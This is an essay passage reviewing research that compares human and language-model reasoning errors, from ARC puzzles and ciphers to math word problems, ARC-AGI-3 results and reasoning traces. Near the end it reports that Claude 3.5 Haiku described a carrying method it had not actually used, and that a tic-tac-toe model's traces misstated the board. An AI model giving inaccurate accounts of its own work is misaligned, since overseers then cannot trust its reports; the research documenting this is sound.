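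LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran the second at three levels of effort. People got 59.9 percent of these puzzles right on a single attempt.

| Model | Accuracy | How much shorter its error programs were than control programs | Errors that used the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
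| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

Like people, the models oversimplified, and their most common mistake was using the wrong feature. When GPT-OSS-120B used more effort, it oversimplified less and its mistaken rules fitted more of the evidence. Since the model did not change, this is fairly good evidence that limited effort causes some of the oversimplifying, at least in that model.

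The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the operations in the rebuilt programs. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.77 for the two GPT-OSS settings that were less accurate than people. For the two model settings that were more accurate than people, they scored between 0.57 and 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

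The better models' mistakes were harder for these classifiers to distinguish from human ones. But better models also make fewer mistakes, which leaves less data for finding a difference. The classifiers used little more than counts of operations, and a more detailed description might separate human and model mistakes.

The method will also tend to miss mistaken rules that are more complicated than the right one, because it can replace lines of the correct program but can't add any. This affects the finding about simplicity, since such rules could be among the half of wrong answers that the method failed to explain.

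The models differed from people much more in which puzzles were hard for them. LeGris and colleagues ranked all 400 puzzles by success rate, once for people and once for each model setting. Each model ranking correlated only weakly with the human one, with ρ between 0.30 and 0.34. The model rankings correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.49 to 0.82, probably partly because three of the four settings were the same model at different levels of effort. People also differ from one another, so a correlation of 1 is the wrong target here too.

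### Students' wrong choices

School tests allow another comparison, because test writers often design wrong options to catch common misunderstandings. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions, 807 of them in mathematics, along with the share of students who had chosen each option. Every question had three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would pick the one students chose most often a third of the time. When the models were wrong, they picked it 49 to 59 percent of the time.

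Model size made little difference to how often a mistake matched the students' favorite wrong answer. The smallest Qwen model chose that answer in 52 percent of its 1,781 mistakes, and the largest chose it in 59 percent of its 435.

Students who answer incorrectly don't all choose the most popular wrong answer either, so these percentages may not be as low as they look. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain their scoring, 30 percent of students choose one wrong answer, 20 percent another and 15 percent the third. Of the students who get that question wrong, 46 percent chose the most popular wrong answer. If real questions are similar, the models, when wrong, chose the most popular wrong answer at least as often as students did.

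The models were worse at capturing how students divided among all three wrong options, with a correlation of 0.28 to 0.37 between the models' probabilities and the students' choices. The question format also mattered. When the models rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, their wrong choices matched the students' most common wrong answer only 39 to 44 percent of the time.

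Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing mathematical errors, but it pools the results from six subjects, so it does not show whether the models' mistakes in mathematics were especially student-like. It also does not show how a model and students arrived at the same wrong option. The model might share the students' misunderstanding, or it might have rated the other options as even less plausible.

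### Biases in the opposite direction

Models do not pick up every human weakness. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six biases that psychologists have found in people's decisions. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Another is framing, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss.

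Kraishan used 30 management scenarios, five for each bias. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision, and the models answered on a numbered scale. A model's score was positive if the detail moved its answer in the direction expected of people, and negative if the answer moved the other way.

Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in people, and it was strong. Framing reliably affected the models, but in the opposite way from people. Three other biases also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, though five scenarios are too few to be confident about any of the three. The models did not show the sixth bias, a tendency to judge events as more likely when examples come easily to mind.

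Longer thinking did not reliably reduce the biases. This is evidence against the common analogy between a reasoning trace and the slow, careful thought that helps people overrule a hasty judgment. Asking the models to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it, but with so few scenarios the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

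The study is small and relies on earlier research for the human pattern, but it shows why researchers need to record the direction of an error as well as its size. A model that reacts strongly to framing, but in the opposite direction from people, shares their fault only in a loose sense.

### Why wrong answers can match when the hard problems differ

Language models can resemble people in which questions they get wrong or in which wrong answers they choose, and one resemblance doesn't imply the other. For example, two solvers could fail on entirely different puzzles but both choose the rightmost shape whenever they failed. Studdiford and Lupyan could compare only which questions were hard, because each of their questions had a single wrong option. Richardson and colleagues compared only the kinds of wrong answer. LeGris and colleagues compared both, and found that models resembled people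 more in their wrong answers than in which puzzles they found hard.

A plausible explanation is that the wrong answers depend largely on the puzzle. Only a few simple rules come close to fitting a given set of examples, so any solver that misses the right rule, human or model, is likely to choose one of those few. Whether it misses the right rule depends more on what the solver finds easy. The rebuilt programs contain some hints that people and models differ in what they find easy. Steps involving arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in 10 to 16 percent of the models' errors but about 5 percent of people's. People left out a single drawing or coloring step more often than models did.

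If this is right, matching wrong answers on a puzzle are weak evidence that people and models reason alike. The coffee and stew questions are better evidence because they have the same structure and correct answer, so the logic can't make one harder than the other. Any agreement about which is harder has to come from what people and models associate with the words, and models learn their associations from human writing. That agreement was 0.40 for Gemma, close to the 0.30 to 0.34 for grid puzzles. When we compare single problems, the two studies conflict much less than the figure of 0.89 suggests.

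Problems that are easy for people can be extremely hard for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a test of 85 visual problems on which three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent. On one task, counting tangled loops, the people solved every problem and the models solved none. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores may be out of date.

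## Which failures are peculiar to language models, and have they lasted?

Critics who think language models reason shallowly rely mostly on failures that people don't share, such as the miscounted loops. They usually look for these failures with a perturbation test, in which they change the surface details of a problem that a model can solve, keep its structure, and see whether accuracy falls. A solver who grasps the structure should do about as well as before, while one who matches the problem to a familiar example should do worse.

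As the four-card puzzle showed, people can fail such tests too, yet several of the best-known studies tested only models.

### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs, as an analogy for the side effects of training a model to predict the next word. They reasoned that a system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

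One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which means moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. When it reversed a list of words, it scored 97 percent if the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent if it was not.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. Ciphers that shift each letter 13 places in the alphabet are over 100 times more common on the internet than ciphers that shift each letter 12 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded one 13-place message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a 12-place shift, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by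 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

GPT-4's wrong answer about the apocalypse is more revealing than its low score. A person who miscounts letters gets gibberish and usually notices. GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence with a similar opening but the wrong meaning, as we would expect from a text predictor that had stopped tracking the letters. However, McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected models to struggle with, so their figures show that the effect exists but not how often it matters.

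Later work on the same cipher suggests that GPT-4 also relied on more than recall when it succeeded with the common shift. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that accuracy generally fell as the shift got larger, as it would if a solver counted step by step and sometimes slipped. But accuracy jumped at 13, the shift that takes the most counting if the solver can count in either direction. Accuracy was also higher when the correct answer was likely text. The models seem to have combined real but unreliable counting with memory and a bias toward plausible text.

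OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, still showed this bias, even though developers also reward reasoning models for correct answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the shift cipher, o1 scored 92 percent for the likeliest answers and 47 percent for the least likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap between likely and unlikely answers was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

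The difference between o1's scores on common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, partly because both were close to perfect. Some of the difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with the same letter, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

By late 2024, the failure on rare tasks had shrunk a lot, but the preference for likely answers had not. Those scores are two years old, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the best models are now. A current model can also write a short program to shift the letters, which would give the right answer even if the bias remains.

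### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Models could have seen the problems during training, so a high score might partly reflect memory. To test this, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and gave the 5,000 new problems to 25 models.

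Most of the models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied between sets of problems that needed identical reasoning. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But the drop from the originals was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

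Adding a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't lowered models' accuracy by up to 65 percent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. Giving the models worked examples with similar distractions did not fix such errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying steps they had seen in training rather than reasoning logically.

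Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute the evidence from changing the numbers in problems. The 50 versions of a problem are about equally hard, so 5,000 answers contain much less information than 5,000 unrelated ones would. When they retested 20 of the models and allowed for differences in difficulty between problems, only 8 showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in 4 of the 8 models.

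The remaining failures had no single cause. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, seemed to have trouble with arithmetic, since its drop disappeared when it wrote code to do the sums. Only two models appeared to rely purely on patterns from training.

This is a good reason to doubt that changing the numbers exposed a general lack of reasoning. It does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a test with 100 original problems can easily miss a small drop. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant details, so their criticism does not apply to the kiwi result.

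That result has a different weakness, because Mirzadeh and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Children can be misled in a similar way. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an answer from the numbers. A competent adult would not, and would probably count the small kiwis too, but the Mirzadeh study does not show how large the gap between the models and adults was.

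*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that irrelevant context caused only one of its models to collapse: GPT-4o-mini, which was also in the 2024 study. The stronger models also mostly handled rewording and format changes. On school problems, then, this failure has largely disappeared from stronger models.

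Language models still fail on some altered versions of harder mathematics problems. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) altered problems from a mathematical olympiad for AI systems by renaming variables, adding plausible distractions or moving the same mathematics to a new setting. Frontier models lost accuracy on some of the altered problems. The published results are examples, so they show that such failures still occur but not how often. Some of the changes also exploit assumptions that mathematicians make without stating them, so they might mislead a strong human competitor too.

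Writing code helps a model with arithmetic, as it did for phi-2, but not with working out which details matter. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method that turns each problem into a program handled the changed versions from GSM-Symbolic worst. This is probably because a computer will run a program even if it is based on a misreading, while a model reasoning in words may still correct the mistake.

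### Puzzles that get longer

Another way to change a problem is to make it longer without changing the rule for solving it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

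Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method made little difference. This looks like evidence that they reason less well than people, because a person who understands the method for 5 disks also understands it for 10.

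Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the study had partly measured how much text a model could write. The models had to list every move, and the largest puzzles needed more moves than they could write out. When he asked for a program to print the moves instead, models could solve a puzzle with 15 disks. He also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution. The study had marked models wrong for failing to solve them.

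The second objection is decisive for the river puzzles. The first explains less, because models were already failing at about 10 disks. Solving 10 disks takes 1,023 moves, and at around 10 tokens a move, listing them takes about 10,000 tokens, well under the models' limit of 64,000.

Simple slips could explain much of the rest. If a solver gets each move right 99 percent of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

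| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Accuracy collapses even though the solver is equally reliable at every move. People would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves without a board to look at, and the study did not test any people. But such mistakes don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which looks more like giving up.

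In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues got language models through a 20-disk puzzle that takes more than a million moves. They asked for one move at a time and chose each by a vote among several attempts. The researchers gave the models the method in advance, so they tested only whether the models could carry it out. Models had failed at that before, but succeeded once the researchers organized the work differently.

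Output limits still affect newer studies. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave seven open models lists of conditions and asked whether they could all be true together. One model, Phi4-reasoning-plus, often reached its output limit even on moderately sized problems, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong. The design does improve on a yes-or-no test, because a model that answers "yes" must also give a solution, which a computer checks, so a guessed "yes" gets no credit.

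### Knowing a definition and using it

In the study of "potemkin understanding", models that had defined a concept correctly often failed to apply it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme. Few people who can explain and recognize a rhyme would make this mistake, although, as the LessWrong reply objected, a person might be able to define a sonnet but not write one.

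In early 2026, models much stronger than GPT-4o showed a similar failure on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the colored-grid puzzles in the same series. It consists of 135 small video games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and receives no rules, instructions or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A player that finishes every level but takes many more actions than those people did will score well below 100 percent.

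The best score on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March was 0.51 percent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes what went wrong in 160 attempts by two models that scored lower. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The game was about pushing shapes to matching targets, but the first level was easy enough to finish by accident. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

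Opus had passed a test using a wrong rule, as Benny did with his decimals. People can make this mistake too, but at least two people without special training had solved every game, though that does not mean an average person could solve them all.

### How ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1 percent to 100

In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 translating games into algebra and working out equations for reflections without being told to. The scores then rose much further. The table combines results from ARC Prize with those that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December:

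| Model | Release, 2026 | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup makes a large difference because it determines how much of its earlier reasoning a model can use. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it saves and loses the rest of its reasoning between actions. The higher scores for the OpenAI and Google models come from a setup that preserves the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

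OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for this change in July. In one game, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a pattern. No leading model had passed the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that a fair comparison requires a standard setup without special settings for each company.

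Each side has a point, because they want to measure different things. A common setup is better for ranking models. But a person playing the game remembers why she made her last move, so a model that can't remember this is at a disadvantage that has little to do with its reasoning. The higher scores are therefore more informative for comparing models with people.

Other software around a model can contribute more than memory. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99 percent on the published games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model. Their software makes the model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Fable 5, they also reran the games with low scores and kept the better result. The people who devised the method deserve some of the credit for that score.

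GPT-6 Astra seems to have needed less help. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt writes that it turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had lacked these abilities four months earlier. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

Cheaper models still fail. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, released in October, scored 89 percent on the first ARC test but only 2.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. So the best models no longer fail this way, at least when they can keep their reasoning, but many others do.

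### What it means when a failure disappears

If a model fails in a way that no competent person would, that is good evidence that it uses a different process. Anyone who understands how to decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12, so GPT-4 cannot have been relying only on the method a person would use. But GPT-4's failure shows a difference in kind between language models and people only if it follows from something that all language models share. If a later language model with more training or computing power no longer fails, the failure did not follow from something they all share.

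Mirzadeh and colleagues had some reason to suspect a deeper problem, since the models they tested used irrelevant details even after seeing worked examples. But newer language models ignore such details in school problems, so the failure is not inherent to language models. The same argument applies to ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose from below 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months.

The best objection is that developers may have fixed each failure separately. Once a failure is well known, they can train models on thousands of similar problems, which does not necessarily improve the models' reasoning on other problems. Some evidence supports this objection. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series, but only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so what it had learned for one did not carry over to the other in the standard setup.

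But memorized answers can't explain GPT-6 Astra's results, because ARC Prize tested it on games outside the public set, each with rules it had to discover. Training on similar games could have taught it a general way of exploring them, which is a real ability even if it works only for games of this type. New tests are needed to find out how far that ability extends, and ARC Prize plans to launch one in early 2027, ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas.

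Even when a language model no longer fails at a task, its score does not show that it does the task the way a human would. When McCoy and colleagues asked o1 to form acronyms from the first letters of words, it got every one right. When they asked it to use the second letters, a much rarer task, it got 99.9 percent right but used far more tokens.

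## When the answer is right, was it reached in the same way?

Two solvers can get the same problem right with very different amounts of work. One example is Problem 9 of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated 60° counterclockwise about the origin. Solvers must find the one point in the fourth quadrant, where x is positive and y is negative, at which the original and rotated curves cross.

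Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes how language models solve this problem. Epoch AI is a research organization that xAI paid to assess its model Grok 4, though Epoch AI kept control of what it published. All the leading models of the time got the answer right, in three steps:

1. Apply the rotation formula to the parabola, which gives x² + 2√3xy + 3y² + 2√3x − 2y − 16 = 0 for the turned curve.
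2. Replace y with x² − 4, which gives 3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.
3. Solve that equation.

A shorter route uses the parabola's symmetry. Turning a shape by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the y-axis and then in a line 30° further round, which here is y = −√3x. The first reflection doesn't change this parabola, because its left and right halves match, so the turned curve is the original reflected in y = −√3x. A curve meets its reflection where it crosses the mirror line, so we solve x² − 4 = −√3x. The positive solution is x = (√19 − √3)/2, which gives y = (3 − √57)/2, or about −2.27.

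The long equation factors into (x² + √3x − 4)(3x² − √3x − 10) = 0, and setting the first factor to zero gives the short equation. The second factor gives two more crossings, in the first and third quadrants, which the short route misses because they are not on the mirror line. The short route settles the question only because the problem states that there is a single crossing in the fourth quadrant. The long route doesn't rely on that statement, since it finds all four crossings.

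Epoch AI calls the long approach "grinding". The difference was greater on a problem that asks how likely it is that the line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution answers a similar question for triangles, uses that result for rectangles, and then builds up to the hexagon. Grok 4 put the hexagon on coordinate axes and calculated a four-dimensional volume with a quadruple integral. Epoch AI thought that the official solution gave more insight into why the answer is true, but that Grok 4's was in some ways safer.

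### How often models use brute force

*Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models use brute force to solve puzzles. The researchers collected the 250 hardest mathematics puzzles and the 250 hardest logic puzzles from the website Braingle, then removed a few that were ambiguous. Each puzzle came with a solution written by a person. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether each human or model solution used brute force.

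Strictly, brute force means trying every candidate, but this study also counted guessing and checking, running code, and calculations that a person could not ordinarily do. A long calculation could therefore count as brute force even if every step followed logically from the last. The judging is another weak point, because o3 assessed its own solutions as well as those of other models. Han and colleagues checked by hand that o3 could tell right answers from wrong ones, but identifying a strategy is harder.

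The table gives the share of puzzles on which a model used brute force but the human solution did not. In the "with help" columns, the model received a hint and was told to reason rigorously and avoid brute force.

| Model | Math | Math, with help | Logic | Logic, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 9.5% | 3.7% | 15.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
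| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.2% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 26.0% |

DeepSeek-V3, the only one of the four that is not a reasoning model, used brute force most often.

On some puzzles, the human solution used brute force and the model's did not. If we count every use, o3 used brute force on 13 percent of the mathematics puzzles, and the human solutions to the same puzzles used it on 11 percent. The gap was wider on the logic puzzles, at about 18 percent for o3 and 8.5 percent for the human solutions. With help, o3 used brute force less often than the human solutions in both sets. The comparison probably understates how often people use brute force, since someone who posts a solution on a puzzle website can leave out the guesses that led to it.

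When o3 used brute force unnecessarily, it could often have found a better method. The instruction without a hint cut its unnecessary brute force on mathematics puzzles from 9.5 to 4.2 percent, and its accuracy stayed at 79.6 percent.

In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. The clues imply that Sandy has 5/7 as much as Sue, and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. Without an instruction to avoid brute force, o3 worked out the ratio and then, according to Han and colleagues, tested every possible amount. With that instruction, it wrote Sue's amount as a first digit, *d*, followed by the remaining digits, *R*. If Sue's amount has six digits, it is 100,000*d* + *R*, and Sandy's is 10*R* + *d*. The ratio then gives 65*R* = 499,993*d*. Since 499,993 is not a multiple of 5, *d* has to be 5, which makes *R* 38,461. So Sue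 has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615.

However, the judge saw only the written solution, so o3 may sometimes have found an answer by trial and error and then written a neater derivation. Other results suggest limits in o3's reasoning. In a puzzle about a six-digit number, one clue used the sum of the number's six rotations (for example, 416723, 167234 and so on). Each digit appears once in every position, so the total is always 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution used this clue first to rule out most candidates, while o3 left it until last, then wrote out all six rotations and added them.

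DeepSeek-R1's use of brute force shows signs of both habit and inability. Han and colleagues also tested whether models could summarize the human solutions. Without help, R1 used brute force on 20 percent of the mathematics puzzles, whether or not it could summarize the solution. With help, the rate fell to 13 percent on puzzles whose solutions it could summarize but rose to 26 percent on the others. R1 therefore seems able to drop the habit when it can follow the better solution. The evidence is thin because only about 35 puzzles had solutions R1 couldn't summarize, and the logic puzzles did not show the same pattern.

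### Comparing written reasoning

Reasoning traces contain more of a model's work than its final solution does. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares traces with recordings of people thinking aloud. The first version of the study included a well-known puzzle about an 8 × 8 checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The task is to determine whether dominoes that each cover two neighboring squares can cover the rest. They can't, because every domino covers one square of each color, and the removed corners are the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other.

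One person explained this in 166 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632. In the passages the researchers quote, R1 first listed the squares along the diagonal as alternately black and white, though they are all the same color. Later it suggested that the opposite corners were the same color. It then concluded that the black and white squares were balanced but that "the parity based on i+j" was not, where *i* and *j* are a square's row and column numbers. This is a contradiction, because a square's color depends on whether *i* + *j* is odd or even. R1 correctly answered that the dominoes can't cover the board, but the reason it gave there was wrong.

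The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think and where their reasoning breaks down* drew on that first version. It reported that people used more abstraction than models, which tended to write long, repetitive chains of steps. But the researchers had only 54 human recordings, and their figures for abstraction (54 percent for people and 36 percent for models) came from 30 traces they labeled by hand.

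A revised version from November 2026 uses 1,346 human recordings and reverses the finding about abstraction. The researchers looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or breaking a problem into parts. After adjusting for length, they found 25 of the 28, including abstraction, more often in the models' traces. People showed more awareness of their situation and of their own limits.

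Trace length is a poor measure of how much thinking someone did because, as Li and colleagues note, people who think aloud often skip steps they know well. The person's trace can even be longer than the model's. On a task about reforming health care, the person used 2,071 tokens and R1 used 747.

The revised study also found that largely the same elements predicted correct answers in people and models. Models typically began by deducing things from the given facts, but their successful traces were more likely to start with identifying the relevant features of the problem. The short solution to the parabola problem starts this way, with noticing a symmetry before calculating anything.

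Correct human traces scored 77 percent higher for logical coherence than incorrect ones, while the difference for models was less than a quarter as large. A model can therefore write a coherent trace and still get the answer wrong. Li and colleagues compared openly available models, most of them much weaker than today's best, so the gap may be different now.

### Looking inside the network

A trace may also misrepresent how a model reached a correct answer. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's computation, as Studdiford and Lupyan did when they switched off parts of models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features influenced one another as the model worked from a question to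 an answer.

When Haiku added two numbers such as 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One path estimated the sum, while the other worked out the last digit exactly. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the paper that gives the details, describes a feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favors answers ending in 5. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the right answer.

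But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Haiku had not used that method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

Mistakes might not have exposed the difference either. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and Haiku's method would also give 85 if the estimate were a little too low.

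The finding affects how much we can rely on the rules that models report. In Beger and colleagues' study, o3 sometimes solved a grid puzzle but gave a wrong or unintended rule. In some of those cases, it may have used a better rule than the one it gave.

People can't fully report their own thinking either. Most adults know at once that 6 + 9 is 15 but couldn't say how their brain produced the answer. An AI system's inaccurate explanation is therefore weak evidence that it reasons worse than people do, though it is a good reason not to treat its explanations as records of how it reached its answers.

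Haiku's explanation also differs from a reasoning trace, because Haiku gave it after answering. A reasoning model writes its trace first and can use what it has written. If it writes down each digit and each carry, and its later steps depend on them, then it is using the school method, whatever happens inside the network at each step. This matters for long sums, because the last digit can correct an estimate only if the estimate is off by less than 5, and getting that close should be harder as the numbers grow.

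Even a trace written before the answer can misdescribe the problem. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives examples from a language model trained to play tic-tac-toe. When the board had one O and six free squares, the model wrote that there were two O's and one free square, yet it still chose one of the best moves. The researchers concluded that measurements of the model's internal activity were better evidence of how it played than its traces.

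The moves are less impressive than they sound. On that board, four of the six free squares are safe for O. On another board in the study, O has two free squares and loses whichever one it takes, so either move counts as optimal, yet the model wrote that its move would force a win. These examples are good evidence that the model's traces were unreliable, but they give little reason to think it was reasoning well in some hidden way.

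Researchers still only partly understand what happens inside these networks, even for arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem. The evidence from Haiku covers short sums in one small model, so it does not show how a leading model finds a proof.

### Does a longer route mean weaker reasoning?

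A shortcut is more worth looking for when the long method is slow or prone to error. AIME contestants work by hand against the clock, so a few minutes of algebra can leave them without time for another problem. A language model can do the same algebra quickly and with little risk of error, so it has less reason to look for a shortcut. Epoch AI says of such long calculations, "Grinds are good, if you can get them." People also choose the long method when calculation is easy. Someone with a calculator will usually just multiply 48 by 52 instead of rewriting it as 50² − 2².

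A better test is a problem where brute force is impractical or impossible without a computer. Problem 15 of the same AIME asks for the number of ways to choose positive integers *a*, *b* and *c*, each no larger than 3⁶, so that a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. There are about 387 million combinations. A short program can check them all, but a person working by hand has to find a pattern in the cubes. When Epoch AI wrote its assessment, no model had solved the problem without running code.

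The brainteasers provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Models did worse on logic puzzles with simple clues and a huge number of possible arrangements than on those with complicated clues and few arrangements, although people had rated the two kinds about equally difficult. Han and colleagues suggest that brute force works only when there are few arrangements to try. Their other explanation is that models have trouble with long chains of deductions.

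Changing a problem can also show what a solver has noticed. If we replace x² with x⁴ in the parabola problem, the long method leads to an equation of degree 16 instead of 4. The short method barely changes, because the new curve has the same symmetry and we only have to solve x⁴ − 4 = −√3x. A solver who understood the first problem should see this immediately. A model that uses the long method could still find the crossing numerically, so we would need to look at its method or ask it to explain why the crossing lies on the line y = −√3x.

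A model that doesn't use a shortcut unprompted may still be able to use it. Li and colleagues turned the patterns they found in successful traces into written guidance and added it to the problems. The guidance raised the accuracy of the stronger models from 59.0 to 64.3 percent, so those models could use a better approach than the one they normally used. It lowered the accuracy of the weakest group by 3.6 points on average.

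The stronger models still have a weakness here, because choosing a method is part of reasoning. A student who uses symmetry only when the teacher suggests it is weaker than one who thinks of it unprompted. But that is a difference of degree, which prompting can reduce, and it is not evidence that the student or the model lacks the concept of symmetry.

The short route has a clearer advantage when we want more than one answer. A computer could show that dominoes can't cover the checkerboard by trying every arrangement, but we would learn nothing from this about a 10 × 10 board. The argument from color works for every board with an even number of squares on each side. Checking boards one by one could never establish that, because there are infinitely many.

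## How far can search replace understanding?

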